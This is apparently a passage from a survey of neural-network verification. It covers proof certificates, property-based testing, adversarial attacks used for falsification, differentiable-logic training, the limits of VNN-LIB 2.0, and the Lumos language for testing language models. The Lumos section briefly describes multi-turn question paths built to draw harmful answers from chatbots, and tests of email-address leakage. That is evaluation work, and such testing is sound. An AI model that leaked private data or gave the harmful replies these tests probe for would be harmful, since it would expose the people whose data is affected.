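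ACT checks the limits it computes by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with those limits, which requires no known answers. For the two-input network at ε = 0.05, the input (0.6, 0.25) gives Y1 = 0.25. If a verifier had computed an upper limit of 0.24 for Y1, this run would expose the mistake. But samples can miss an error, and the check did not prevent ACT's ten penalties.

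Developers can also prove parts of a verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that splits the input region into smaller pieces. A mistake there could lose a piece, along with any violation inside it. The proof covers a model written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Automated tests, rather than a proof, check the actual Python code against the conditions in the model.

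### Proof certificates

Proving a whole verifier correct is much harder. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as close to infeasible for a mature tool. With proof certificates, people only have to trust the much simpler program that checks each unsat answer.

The two-input network at ε = 0.05 has a very short certificate. Within the permitted limits both ReLUs are active, so Y0 = x0 − x1 and Y1 = x1. A violation, counting ties, would have to meet three conditions:

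−x0 ≤ −0.55  
x1 ≤ 0.25  
x0 − 2·x1 ≤ 0

Multiplying the conditions by 1, 2 and 1 and adding them cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false, so no violation exists. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 2, 1). Finding the multipliers can take a lot of work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that both ReLUs are active. When a verifier splits a problem into thousands of cases, each case needs its own certificate.

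*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind with fractions in place of rounded numbers, so that the checker can use exact arithmetic and nobody has to trust the solver. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers and could make rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues report that another checker for Marabou's proofs, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes the Imandra checker as the first neural-network proof checker that was itself proved correct.

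Proof size is another obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps from proofs. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

Few verifiers produce proofs, and most of those that do use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in Alethe, an existing format for SMT solvers, so an independent checker can read them. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests. If ACT had supplied proofs for its 200 vision-transformer answers, the organisers could have checked those answers without waiting for another tool to solve the same queries.

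To check a certificate, a checker needs the exact query, including whether each inequality is strict, and an exact definition of the network. At ε = 1/15, if the last condition is non-strict, the same three multipliers give 0 ≤ 0, which is true, so they prove nothing. If the condition is strict, they give 0 < 0, which is false, so the proof succeeds. Two checkers with different definitions of an ONNX operator could accept proofs of contradictory answers to the same query.

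A proof about real numbers also doesn't automatically apply to the deployed network. At ε = 0.05 the two-input network has a margin of 0.05, and 32-bit rounding changes its scores by less than a millionth, so the proof still holds. The same approach could work for a larger network, given a proof that its rounding errors always stay below the margin. That proof would have to cover every order of operations the computer might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

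## Can the same specification also drive testing and training?

One specification could in principle serve verification, testing and training. A test runs the actual network, so it includes the rounding that many proofs leave out. It can also find violations in networks too large for any verifier. Training can use the same requirement to adjust the weights before anyone attempts a proof. The difficulty is that each property has to hold "for all" the inputs it covers, and testing and training tools only look at some of them.

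### Generating tests from a property

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, presented NOMOS, a language for properties that compare several runs of a model. A k-safety property takes k runs to check, so monotonicity is a 2-safety property. One of their examples uses COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. It requires that a person's predicted risk never fall when their number of felonies rises. Here is the specification with more descriptive variable names:

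```
input person;
var felonies := getFeat(person, 1);
var more := felonies + randInt(1, 10);
var changed := setFeat(person, 1, more);
requires more <= 20;
output risk1;
output risk2;
{
  risk1 = predict(person)
  risk2 = predict(changed)
}
ensures risk1 <= risk2;
```

The `requires` line limits the inputs, and the `ensures` line sets the condition the outputs must meet. The code in curly brackets is ordinary Python that runs the model, which returns 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high risk.

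NOMOS translates the specification into a test program, which repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random person from the dataset's test set.
2. Add between 1 and 10 felonies, and start again if the total exceeds 20.
3. Run the model on both versions of the person.
4. Record a bug if the second risk is lower than the first.

This is metamorphic testing. Nobody has to know the right risk for either version, only how the two should compare.

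In the 2023 version of the paper, the team wrote 32 properties for models in five domains:

| Domain | Example of a property | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular data (reoffending and credit) | More felonies must not lower the predicted risk | 16 of 22 |
| Images | A model that recognises a blurred digit must recognise the sharp original | 1 of 1 |
| Speech | A model that recognises a command through white noise must recognise it without the noise | 1 of 1 |
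| Text | Adding complaints to a hotel review must not make its predicted sentiment more positive | 4 of 4 |
| Game control | A spacecraft that lands safely must also do so when the ground is lower | 4 of 4 |

The team ran 5,000 tests for each property and model, and repeated this ten times with different random choices. For the felony property, a run found an average of 42.9 distinct bugs in the neural network and 3.5 in a decision tree. The tests found no violations of six properties on any model, but for four of those properties, this was only because the models almost ignored the feature in question.

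The team also tested the reverse wording, that predicted risk must not rise when the number of felonies falls. If both wordings cover every possible pair of people within the same limits, they are the same requirement, because swapping the two people turns one into the other. A verifier would then give the same answer to both. But the tests found 42.9 bugs per run in the neural network for the original wording and none for the reverse, probably because each test starts from a real person in the test set, and few of those people have many felonies to remove.

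Christakis and colleagues suggest that verifiers could also use NOMOS specifications. The felony property could become a VNN-LIB 2.0 query that declares two networks. The spacecraft property would be much harder to translate, because its Python code runs 20 games with random events.

### Searching for violations with attacks

Random tests easily miss rare violations, as the two-input network showed. With original input (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.067, only about one permitted input in 72,000 gives label 1 the higher score, so 5,000 random tests would find no violation 93% of the time.

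Adversarial attacks find such inputs faster by using the gradient, which measures how a small change to each input affects the scores. Here label 1's lead is

Y1 − Y0 = 2·x1 − x0,

so it grows when x0 falls or x1 rises. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full ε in the direction that helps. It goes straight to (0.533, 0.267), where the scores are 0.266 and 0.267, and so finds a violation in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, often from random starting points, and moves back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

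Adversarial attacks normally look only for a change of label, so they can test only robustness. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, removed this limit by adding layers to the network that turn any violation of a property into a change of label. They call this property reduction. One example is DroNet, which reads a drone's camera image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. If the probability is at most 0.1, the drone must steer no more than 5 degrees either way. The reduction turns this requirement into two robustness problems, one for steering too far in each direction.

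Their tool, DNNF, reads properties in DNNP, according to its page on PyPI. DNNV uses the same language, so one file can go to both attacks and verifiers. The team compared five attacks and a random testing tool, TensorFuzz, with verifiers of the time, allowing an hour for each run:

| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by attacks and TensorFuzz | Violations found by verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
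| DAVE (self-driving) | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DroNet | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The verifiers could not run on DroNet. They did well on the tiny ACAS Xu networks, where the other tools found only three more violations. Across all benchmarks, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. Network size made little difference to this time. On a DAVE network with eight times as many neurons, the median rose from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds.

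The gap is probably smaller today, because verifiers have improved and many now run an attack first. The DroNet and digit properties also cover every possible image, including random static, so a violation may involve an image that no camera would produce.

The study also shows how easily a search can miss violations. TensorFuzz found the most violations of the six tools on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but none on DAVE, which has 30,000. The attack DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger one, possibly because it ran with its default settings. Results can also vary by chance between runs. In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021), a sampling-based search failed to find a violation in four of 100 runs on an ACAS Xu network that violates property 2.

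Researchers have since extended the idea of attacking a specification. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) builds a network from data and searches it for violations using both DNNF and DNNV. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose attacks on rules about recognisable concepts, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign".

### AIMOS, a testing tool inside CAISAR

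CAISAR can call AIMOS, a metamorphic testing tool also from CEA-List. The user chooses a transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation or added noise, and AIMOS works out how the expected outputs change. For instance, if mirroring an image should swap the labels "left" and "right", AIMOS swaps them in the property before testing it.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues used AIMOS to check whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks treat mirror-image situations alike. Agreement ranged from 89.7% for the networks used after a "clear of conflict" advisory to 99.8% for those used after a strong right turn advisory. The team calls this sensitivity to mirroring low but noticeable, although at 89.7%, about one mirrored situation in ten received inconsistent advice. None of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties requires this symmetry, so the test covered behaviour that the usual verification benchmark leaves out.

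*AIMOS* (Lemesle, Varasse et al., 2023) describes an industrial application of the tool. CEA-List says AIMOS can also check how a model performs on blurred or badly exposed images.

### Turning a formula into a loss

A simple way to train on a specification is to feed the violations that tests find back into training. Christakis and colleagues tried this with the spacecraft game. They trained ten controllers normally and ten with extra practice from starting positions that had caused violations. From each run, they picked the saved controller with the fewest bugs. These controllers averaged 16.7 bugs with normal training and 10.9 with the extra practice, and none was free of bugs.

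Differentiable logic uses the formula itself. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong a network is, by making small changes to the weights. A differentiable logic turns a property into an additional loss. In the simplest version, the loss is zero when the formula holds and grows with the size of the violation. The condition Y0 ≥ Y1 becomes

max(0, Y1 − Y0).

At the input (0.5, 0.3), the two-input network has scores of 0.2 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.1.

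Suppose training can change one weight, w, in the formula Y0 = ReLU(w·x0 − x1), and w starts at 1. At (0.5, 0.3) the loss is 0.6 − 0.5·w, so increasing w reduces it. At w = 1.2 both scores are 0.3 and the loss is zero. Because (0.5, 0.3) is the worst permitted input at ε = 0.1, the new network satisfies Y0 ≥ Y1 on the whole permitted square. This result depends heavily on the choice of input. If training had used (0.55, 0.25) instead, or any of 15 in every 16 permitted inputs, the loss would have been zero from the start and w would not have changed.

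A logic also needs rules for combining conditions. Here is one rule for each connective:

- For "A and B", add the two losses. The sum is zero only if both conditions hold.
- For "A or B", take the smaller loss. It is zero if at least one condition holds.

Suppose the second condition is Y0 ≥ 0.25. At (0.5, 0.3) in the original network, this condition has a loss of 0.05. Joining the two conditions with "and" then gives a loss of 0.15, and joining them with "or" gives 0.05.

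Another possible rule for "and" is to take the larger loss, here 0.1, but training then targets only the worse violation. Adding the losses avoids this, but it counts a condition twice if someone writes it twice. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that no rule can respond to both conditions, ignore repetition and give the same result however the conditions are grouped. Two specifications that are equivalent for verification can therefore produce different networks when used for training.

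Ties cause a similar mismatch. The loss max(0, Y1 − Y0) is zero when the scores are equal, so it cannot distinguish Y0 > Y1 from Y0 ≥ Y1. No continuous loss can be zero whenever Y0 > Y1 and positive when Y0 = Y1.

### How Vehicle produces the loss

Vehicle can compile the same specification file into verifier queries and a loss function for training. A Python training program gives Vehicle the file, the name of a property and a choice of logic, and Vehicle returns a function that calculates how badly the network violates the property. The rest of the program is standard training code. In 2025 Vehicle offered five logics: DL2, which dates from 2019, and four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Product, Łukasiewicz and Yager), which treat truth as a matter of degree.

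The compiler separates the limits on the quantified variables from the condition on the network. In the crosswind example, the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres define where to sample sensor readings. The condition

−1.25 < c + 2·a0 − a1 < 1.25

becomes the loss. If the readings are a0 = 1 and a1 = 0 and the network returns c = 0, the middle expression equals 2. This is 0.75 above the upper limit, so under the simple rule the loss is 0.75.

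Vehicle has to solve equations to remove the readings in metres before it can send a specification to a verifier. Training doesn't require this step, because a program can choose the readings, scale them and run the network. Daggitt and colleagues say that any well-typed specification can become a loss, depending on the logic. People can therefore train a network for requirements that Vehicle cannot send to a verifier, such as those with non-linear conditions.

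Daggitt and colleagues also report an Agda proof that the loss and the verifier queries are "logically equivalent in some general sense". A loss calculated from a finite sample can be zero even when the property fails, so this proof must concern an idealised loss that covers every input. They acknowledge that training does not guarantee the property, and they call finding a way to guarantee it an open problem.

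### Which logic trains best?

Flinkow and colleagues compared their own logic, QLL, with DL2, four fuzzy logics and STL, a logic designed for signals that change over time. They trained image classifiers by combining two losses, one for wrong predictions and one for violations of the property. For the second, they used PGD to look for the worst input near each training image. They then used Vehicle to send the same formula to the verifier Marabou.

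Marabou proved robustness for an average of 46.0% of cases on handwritten digits and 23.2% on clothing images for networks trained with QLL. DL2 reached at most 10.4%, and the others stayed at zero. Another property concerned confusing clothing with footwear, which is a worse error than confusing items within either group. On this property, QLL reached 97.4%, DL2 31.0%, and STL at most 28.4%.

QLL replaces "larger" and "smaller" with smooth approximations, so every condition always influences training. No formula ever counts as fully satisfied in QLL, whereas max(0, Y1 − Y0) stops affecting training once Y0 reaches Y1. Training with QLL can therefore keep widening the margin, which probably makes the property easier to prove.

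The comparison comes from the paper that proposes QLL. The robustness results varied widely, with a spread of 23.2 percentage points either side of the 46.0% figure. Even with QLL, Marabou could not prove robustness in most cases. The paper also presents a close match between attack results and verifier results as distinctive of QLL, which suggests that with the other logics, surviving an attack was a poor guide to whether a proof would succeed.

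*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) defines differentiable logics in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, which makes it possible to check claims about their rules.

A network can also reduce its loss by satisfying a requirement trivially. If DroNet always predicted a high probability of collision, it would satisfy its steering requirement, which applies only when that probability is at most 0.1. A verifier would also prove the property for this useless network, but training can push a network towards such a solution. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) proposes a loss to avoid these shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) measures accuracy and how often each part of a formula holds, because success on the whole formula can hide a trivial solution.

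Cordeiro and colleagues call differentiable logic the "weakest form" of property-based training. Certified training gives stronger guarantees but supports fewer kinds of property. One version computes the loss from limits that hold across the whole permitted region, as in bound propagation. For the two-input network at ε = 0.05, the limits from the earlier example, Y0 ≥ 0.3 and Y1 ≤ 0.25, give a loss of max(0, 0.25 − 0.3) = 0. This zero loss proves the property, at least in exact arithmetic, which a zero loss at a single input would not.

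### What a good result means

The same specification can produce three kinds of good result:

| Back end | Good result | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | unsat | No permitted input violates the property | The verifier may have a bug or ignore rounding |
| Testing tool or attack | No violation found | The inputs it tried meet the property | Any other input may violate it |
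| Training with a differentiable logic | A lower loss | The violations it measured became smaller | Violations may remain, and later training may bring others back |

These differences come mainly from how each tool handles "for all". A verifier covers every point in the permitted region. NOMOS takes records of people from a test set and adds random changes. An attack follows a few paths towards a violation. Training usually checks points near the training examples, while the network is still changing.

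If 5,000 independent random tests all pass, people can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of inputs drawn the same way violate the property. An attack that finds no violation doesn't support such a claim, because its inputs are not a random sample. A low failure rate also doesn't help much if an adversary can choose the input.

Counterexamples are much easier to compare, because a counterexample is equally valid whether it comes from a verifier, a random test or an attack. By contrast, a single test can prove a property that begins with "there exists", but no number of failed tests can disprove it.

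### The case for sharing one specification

The clearest practical benefit of sharing a specification is early falsification. A team can attack a new network within seconds, fix any failures it finds, and run the verifier only on the properties that survive. A shared file should also reduce errors from rewriting the specification and mismatches between training and verification, but the experiments here compare tools and logics, and none measures how many errors a shared file prevents.

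Sharing a specification also makes it easier to mistake a passed test for a proof, especially if one program collects all the results. According to OCaml's page for the package, CAISAR added AIMOS in June 2023 as a "prover". The term comes from Why3, the platform CAISAR is built on, but AIMOS proves nothing about inputs it hasn't tried. CEA-List also says that AIMOS "ensures that AI models are robust to disturbances", which tests alone cannot do.

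Verifier output has a similar problem. SobolBox can return "unsat" after only sampling inputs, and a program that reads only that word cannot distinguish the result from a proof. A tool that has only sampled inputs should return "unknown" and report how many it tried and how it chose them. A training report should include the final loss and the result of a separate check of the trained network, by a verifier if possible.

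## Which safety requirements still cannot be written in a shared format?

VNN-LIB 2.0 can compare several runs or networks, but every query still asks whether a single set of inputs makes all its assertions true. The grammar that Roy and colleagues print has no quantifiers or probabilities, and no variables for quantities outside the networks. Many ordinary safety requirements do not fit this shape:

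| Requirement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| For every state, there is a safe action | A query cannot contain "for all" |
| At most 1% of inputs fail | A query cannot refer to a probability distribution |
| The car never leaves the road | A query covers a fixed number of network runs |
| An input is either "no" or "yes" | VNN-LIB can state this, but it slows verifiers down |
| The network is right on realistic images | Nobody has an exact definition of "realistic" |
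| If a pedestrian is present, brake | Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels |

### For every state, a safe action

Suppose a network s takes a vehicle's state x and an action u, both between −1 and 1, and returns a positive number if the action is safe in that state. The requirement is

for all x, there exists u such that s(x, u) > 0.

Vehicle and CAISAR reject alternating quantifiers like these, because a query cannot express them.

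If there are only a few actions, an author can declare s once for each of them. For example, if s(x, u) = 0.3 − |x − u|, an action is safe when it lies within 0.3 of the state. With the actions −1, 0 and 1, the verifier looks for a state in which all three copies of s return at most zero. It finds x = 0.5 and returns sat, although the untried action u = 0.5 would be safe. With −0.5 and 0.5 added to the list, every state is within 0.25 of some action and the answer is unsat. An unsat answer proves the requirement, but a sat answer may only mean that the list was too short. The method also becomes impractical when an action has many parts, because trying five values for each of ten parts would require almost ten million copies of the network.

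Another way is to supply a rule that picks the action. Given a controller network c, a verifier can check that s(x, c(x)) is always positive, which is an ordinary property of two networks. If the property holds, the controller always outputs a safe action, so one always exists. If it fails for some x, either no safe action exists there or the controller output an unsafe action when a safe one existed.

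Control engineers also use barrier functions, which are positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The system can stay inside if, at every point on the edge, some permitted control input stops the function from falling. For example, let x change at a rate of x + u, with u between −2 and 2, and let b(x) = 1 − |x|. At the edge x = 1, b falls at a rate of 1 + u, so any permitted u of −1 or less stops it from falling. Because this rate is linear in u, checking the extreme value u = −2 is enough, and the condition can be written without "there exists". If u could only vary between −0.5 and 0.5, no permitted input would stop b from falling.

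*SEEV* (2024) applies exact conditions of this kind to a barrier function b that is a ReLU network. This requires extra conditions for states where a ReLU switches between active and inactive, because b has no single slope there. The conditions also include the equations of motion.

Requirements with alternating quantifiers can be expressed in a formal logic. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines one that allows "for all" and "there exists" in any order. One of its example properties is that every possible output has an input that produces it. The two-input network from earlier sections does not have this property because its scores are never negative. For ReLU networks and linear conditions, Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every statement in the logic. The proof replaces each ReLU with a choice between its two states, which turns the network into a formula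 about linear arithmetic. Bollig aims to show what is possible in theory and does not offer an optimal algorithm.

### At most 1% of inputs fail

The two-input network can meet a limit on the share of inputs that fail and still get a sat answer. For the original input (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.075, the inputs that give label 1 the higher score fill about 0.7% of the permitted square, so the network meets a 1% limit if all inputs in the square are equally likely. But a verifier can return sat after finding just one of these inputs, so the answer would be the same if half the square failed.

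An author can prove a limit on how many inputs fail by cutting the square into 10,000 equal boxes and sending a query for each. Violations occur in only 81 boxes, so the other 9,919 queries return unsat and at most 0.81% of inputs can fail. This is practical because the input has only two dimensions. For a 28 × 28 image, even cutting each pixel's range in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Random tests scale much better but give only statistical confidence. In this example, the true failure rate is so close to the limit that showing the network meets the limit would take a few thousand tests.

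Both methods need a probability distribution, and VNN-LIB has no way to state one. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural networks would benefit from a probabilistic specification language, and mention ProbCompCert as an early project in that direction.

### Behaviour over time

The crosswind requirement, with its limits of −3.25 and 3.25 on the sensor readings, covers one step of the full requirement, which is that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. In the original problem, which Daggitt and colleagues described in 2022, the road extends 3 units either side of the centre, the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25, and the wind speed can change by up to 1 at each step.

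A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can cover ten steps by declaring the controller ten times, but it cannot express a requirement that something never happens, because that covers an unlimited number of steps. Even a ten-step query is awkward to write, because each step adds two unknown quantities, the change in wind and the sensor error, but only one new sensor reading. Someone has to eliminate the extra unknowns by algebra first. Daggitt and colleagues avoided this by proving the full requirement in a proof assistant and sending only the one-step condition to the verifier.

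Some requirements are about what must happen eventually. Bollig's example is a system variable that may reach a critical threshold but must fall back below it in the near future. Checking this requires looking at more than one step.

Physical systems also move continuously between steps. Engineers describe this movement with differential equations, which VNN-LIB cannot express. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control such systems. Tools for these problems include CORA and NNV, which are also entered in VNN-COMP.

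For a system with a fixed controller, a barrier function, called a barrier certificate in this case, can turn a requirement about all future times into a condition on individual states. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU network is a valid certificate. SMT solvers or optimisation software can check this condition to prove that a certificate is valid or show that it is faulty. Ren and colleagues believe their method is the first that can show a certificate is faulty. A system with a faulty certificate may still be safe, because a different certificate might work.

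### Inputs that can only be "no" or "yes"

VNN-LIB 2.0 can state exactly that an input is 0 or 1. An author can use an `or`, or a single non-linear equation:

```
(assert (== (* X[0] (- X[0] 1.0)) 0.0))
```

If the ONNX file takes whole numbers, the query can also declare the input as `int32` and limit it to 0 or 1. This doesn't work for queries over the real numbers, which must use the type `real` throughout.

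The usual shortcut is to let a yes/no input take any value from 0 to 1, which can cause false alarms. Suppose a network returns 1 − |2x − 1|, where x is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", and its output must stay at or below 0.5. The network meets this requirement because it returns 0 for both answers. But a verifier that can choose any x from 0 to 1 can report a violation at x = 0.5, where the output is 1.

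Categorical inputs cause a similar problem. A network may receive one of three aircraft types as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Limiting each number to the range from 0 to 1 also allows an aircraft of all three types or of none. An assertion that the numbers add up to 1 rules these out, but still allows an aircraft that is half one type and half another.

### Realistic inputs

Developers want an image classifier to be right on the images it will receive, which make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Researchers call this part the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition, so specifications replace it with a small region around each training image.

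These regions leave out many realistic images. If a photograph has a sharp edge between black and white, moving the camera enough to shift the image by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1. The new photograph is just as realistic, but lies far outside a region that lets each pixel change by at most 0.05. A network can therefore pass every query and still fail on ordinary photographs. The regions also contain images that no camera would produce, such as the original photograph with faint random static.

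Using more images leaves fewer gaps but takes more queries. Cordeiro and colleagues put the size of training sets at thousands to hundreds of millions of items.

### If a pedestrian is present, brake

Writing this requirement in VNN-LIB would mean defining which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. The definition would have to cover every position, size, posture, type of clothing and lighting condition. Bollig argues, using the example of recognising dogs, that anyone who could write down such a definition would probably not need a neural network.

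Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, suggest using a second network as the definition. They call it a specification network, and their language is NeSAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. Their example is a car that must slow down at a stop sign. Here is the pedestrian version, with plain words in place of their symbols:

```
{ x1 = x2 }
  y1 <- driver(x1) and y2 <- detector(x2)
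{ y2 = yes implies y1 = brake }
```

The top line requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle line runs them, and the last line gives the condition their outputs must meet. A verifier then searches for an image that the detector classifies as showing a pedestrian but for which the driver network does not brake.

In 2022 this needed a new language, because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not refer to two networks. VNN-LIB 2.0 can. Here is the query for an imaginary camera with two pixels:

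```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network driver
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(declare-network detector
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== V[0] X[0]) (== V[1] X[1])))
(assert (> W[1] W[0]))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

`W[1]` is the detector's score for "pedestrian" and `W[0]` its score for "no pedestrian". `Y[1]` is the driver's score for braking and `Y[0]` its score for carrying on. So the format can state the requirement once somebody supplies a detector.

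#### The experiments

Cordeiro and colleagues say in passing that NeSAL has no implementation, but this is wrong. Xie and colleagues built a verifier called NSV by extending Marabou, and published its code and their specification networks. They ran it on 2,200 tasks on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector recognises class c, the classifier outputs c | Counterexamples, except for one timeout | All proved |
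| If an image resembles the training data, the classifier is confident | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |
| Two networks give the same outputs to within ε | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |

The networks were tiny, with at most 105 hidden neurons, and the team shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 × 16 pixels to keep verification feasible. The team had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, which explains why so many failed.

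The proofs for traffic signs are harder to explain. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution made the property true. The detectors, which had only 15 hidden neurons, may also never have recognised anything, which would make the property trivially true. One query per detector, searching for an image it accepts, would have settled this, but the paper reports no such check and does not give the detectors' accuracy.

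For the second property, the specification network defines "realistic". It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. Autoencoders tend to rebuild an image well only if it resembles their training images, so the property covers only images with a small rebuilding error. Without this condition, Marabou's counterexamples often looked like random noise, and the team found none that resembled a real digit. With it, the two counterexamples they print look much more like digits. This helps developers, who can learn more from a misread digit than from noise, but two selected pictures are limited evidence.

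An autoencoder can also be a poor measure of realism. For example, one that replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average rebuilds a blank grey image perfectly and makes its largest error on a sharp edge, so it would accept the blank image and reject the edge.

#### When the defining network is wrong

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the property does not constrain the driver network on that image. A proof still has some value, because if the detector recognises 99% of pedestrian images in a representative test, the driver network must brake for at least those 99%. This guarantee relies on a measurement as well as a proof, and it can be no better than the detector.

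The 99% figure may also mask systematic errors. If the detector and the driver network were trained on the same photographs, and few of those showed people in wheelchairs, both may miss them. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply reference detectors.

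Mistakes in the other direction cause false violations. The verifier searches all permitted images for a disagreement between the two networks, so it is likely to find static that fools the detector. The driver network may be right not to brake for such an image. To pass, it would have to brake for every image that the detector wrongly accepts, which could be dangerous on a motorway. Adding an autoencoder to the property would remove some of these images but introduce a third network that could be wrong.

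### Properties of language models: Lumos

A chatbot might be required never to reveal a private email address. The prompt and reply are text, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for such requirements that also covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

A Lumos specification is a program that generates one random test and decides whether the model passes it. Lumos runs the program many times and estimates how often the model passes. Here is a shortened version of a specification for braking in rain:

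```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
  obstacle := sample(barrier or empty road)
  scene    := car + obstacle + rain
  image    := tool-call(Scenic, scene)
  answer   := model(image + question)
  truth    := "yes" if obstacle is barrier, else "no"
toEstimate(judge(answer, truth) = 1)
```

The first line specifies 200 tests and 95% confidence. The program then chooses whether a barrier blocks the road, and Scenic, a tool for generating driving scenes, produces a picture of the result. The model must say whether the vehicle needs to stop. The program's choice determines the right answer, which the judge compares with the model's reply.

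In the full language, the scene is a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations such as "ahead". Graphs can also describe conversations. In one specification, each node is a question that might draw out a harmful answer, and edges join similar questions. The program follows a random path through three nodes, submits the questions in that order, and counts a success only if all three replies are safe.

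Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models with seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. These are the 95% ranges for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the car need to stop? | LLaVA-1.5 | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 | 89–96% | 50–62% |
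| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA-1.5 | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

LLaVA's braking score in clear weather is more worrying than the 3–10% result, which the paper highlights as a critical safety failure. If barriers appeared in half the scenes, LLaVA did worse than guessing, and in one case it said the road was clear when a barrier was straight ahead. The 3–10% result comes from a question whose right answer was always "yes". In the failure the paper prints, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because visibility was poor, and a human instructor might agree.

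The sample sizes may not be exactly as described. The paper gives Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather as 83.2%, which would be 166.4 correct answers out of 200.

#### What kind of guarantee this is

A Lumos result is a range for the probability that a model passes a test drawn from the distribution the program defines. It does not rule out failures. Even if a model passed all 200 tests, the range would start at about 98.2%.

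The range also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of safe replies, a perfectly safe model will score about 95%, and running more tests will only narrow the range around that wrong score. Some judges are language models. Lumos requires the judge and other tools to keep no memory between tests and to behave the same way throughout, because otherwise the statistics would not be valid.

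Lumos can also use Beaver, a verifier that bounds the probability of a bad reply across everything a model could generate for one prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues ran Beaver on 50 random prompts for each of ten specifications about leaking email addresses. On average, the four-billion-parameter Qwen-3 kept the address private with a probability of between 52% and 76%, so the average chance of a leak was at least 24%. When the team sampled only one reply to each prompt, the range was 94–99%. They say the gap arises because single replies reflect only the model's default way of choosing words.

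Lumos has very little in common with VNN-LIB:

| | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Lumos |
|---|---|---|
| What the author describes | Limits on numbers | A way of generating tests |
| What the tool needs | The network file | Permission to send prompts |
| Inputs covered | All that meet the limits | A random sample |
| Who decides what counts as a failure | A formula | A judge program |
| Result | sat or unsat | A range for a probability |

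Chaudhary and colleagues argue that ordinary verifiers cannot handle modern language models because their methods do not scale, their bounds become too loose, and companies often keep the weights secret. They also argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, so a query for a single bad prompt would almost always return sat. Translating between VNN-LIB and Lumos would therefore achieve little, because the two languages are used to ask different questions.

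### Is the language the bottleneck?

Cordeiro and colleagues describe neural-network verification as a challenge in language design, and the first months of VNN-LIB 2.0 partly support this view. Once authors could write queries that version 1.0 could not express, several verifiers soon solved some of them, so the old format had been an obstacle for properties of this kind.

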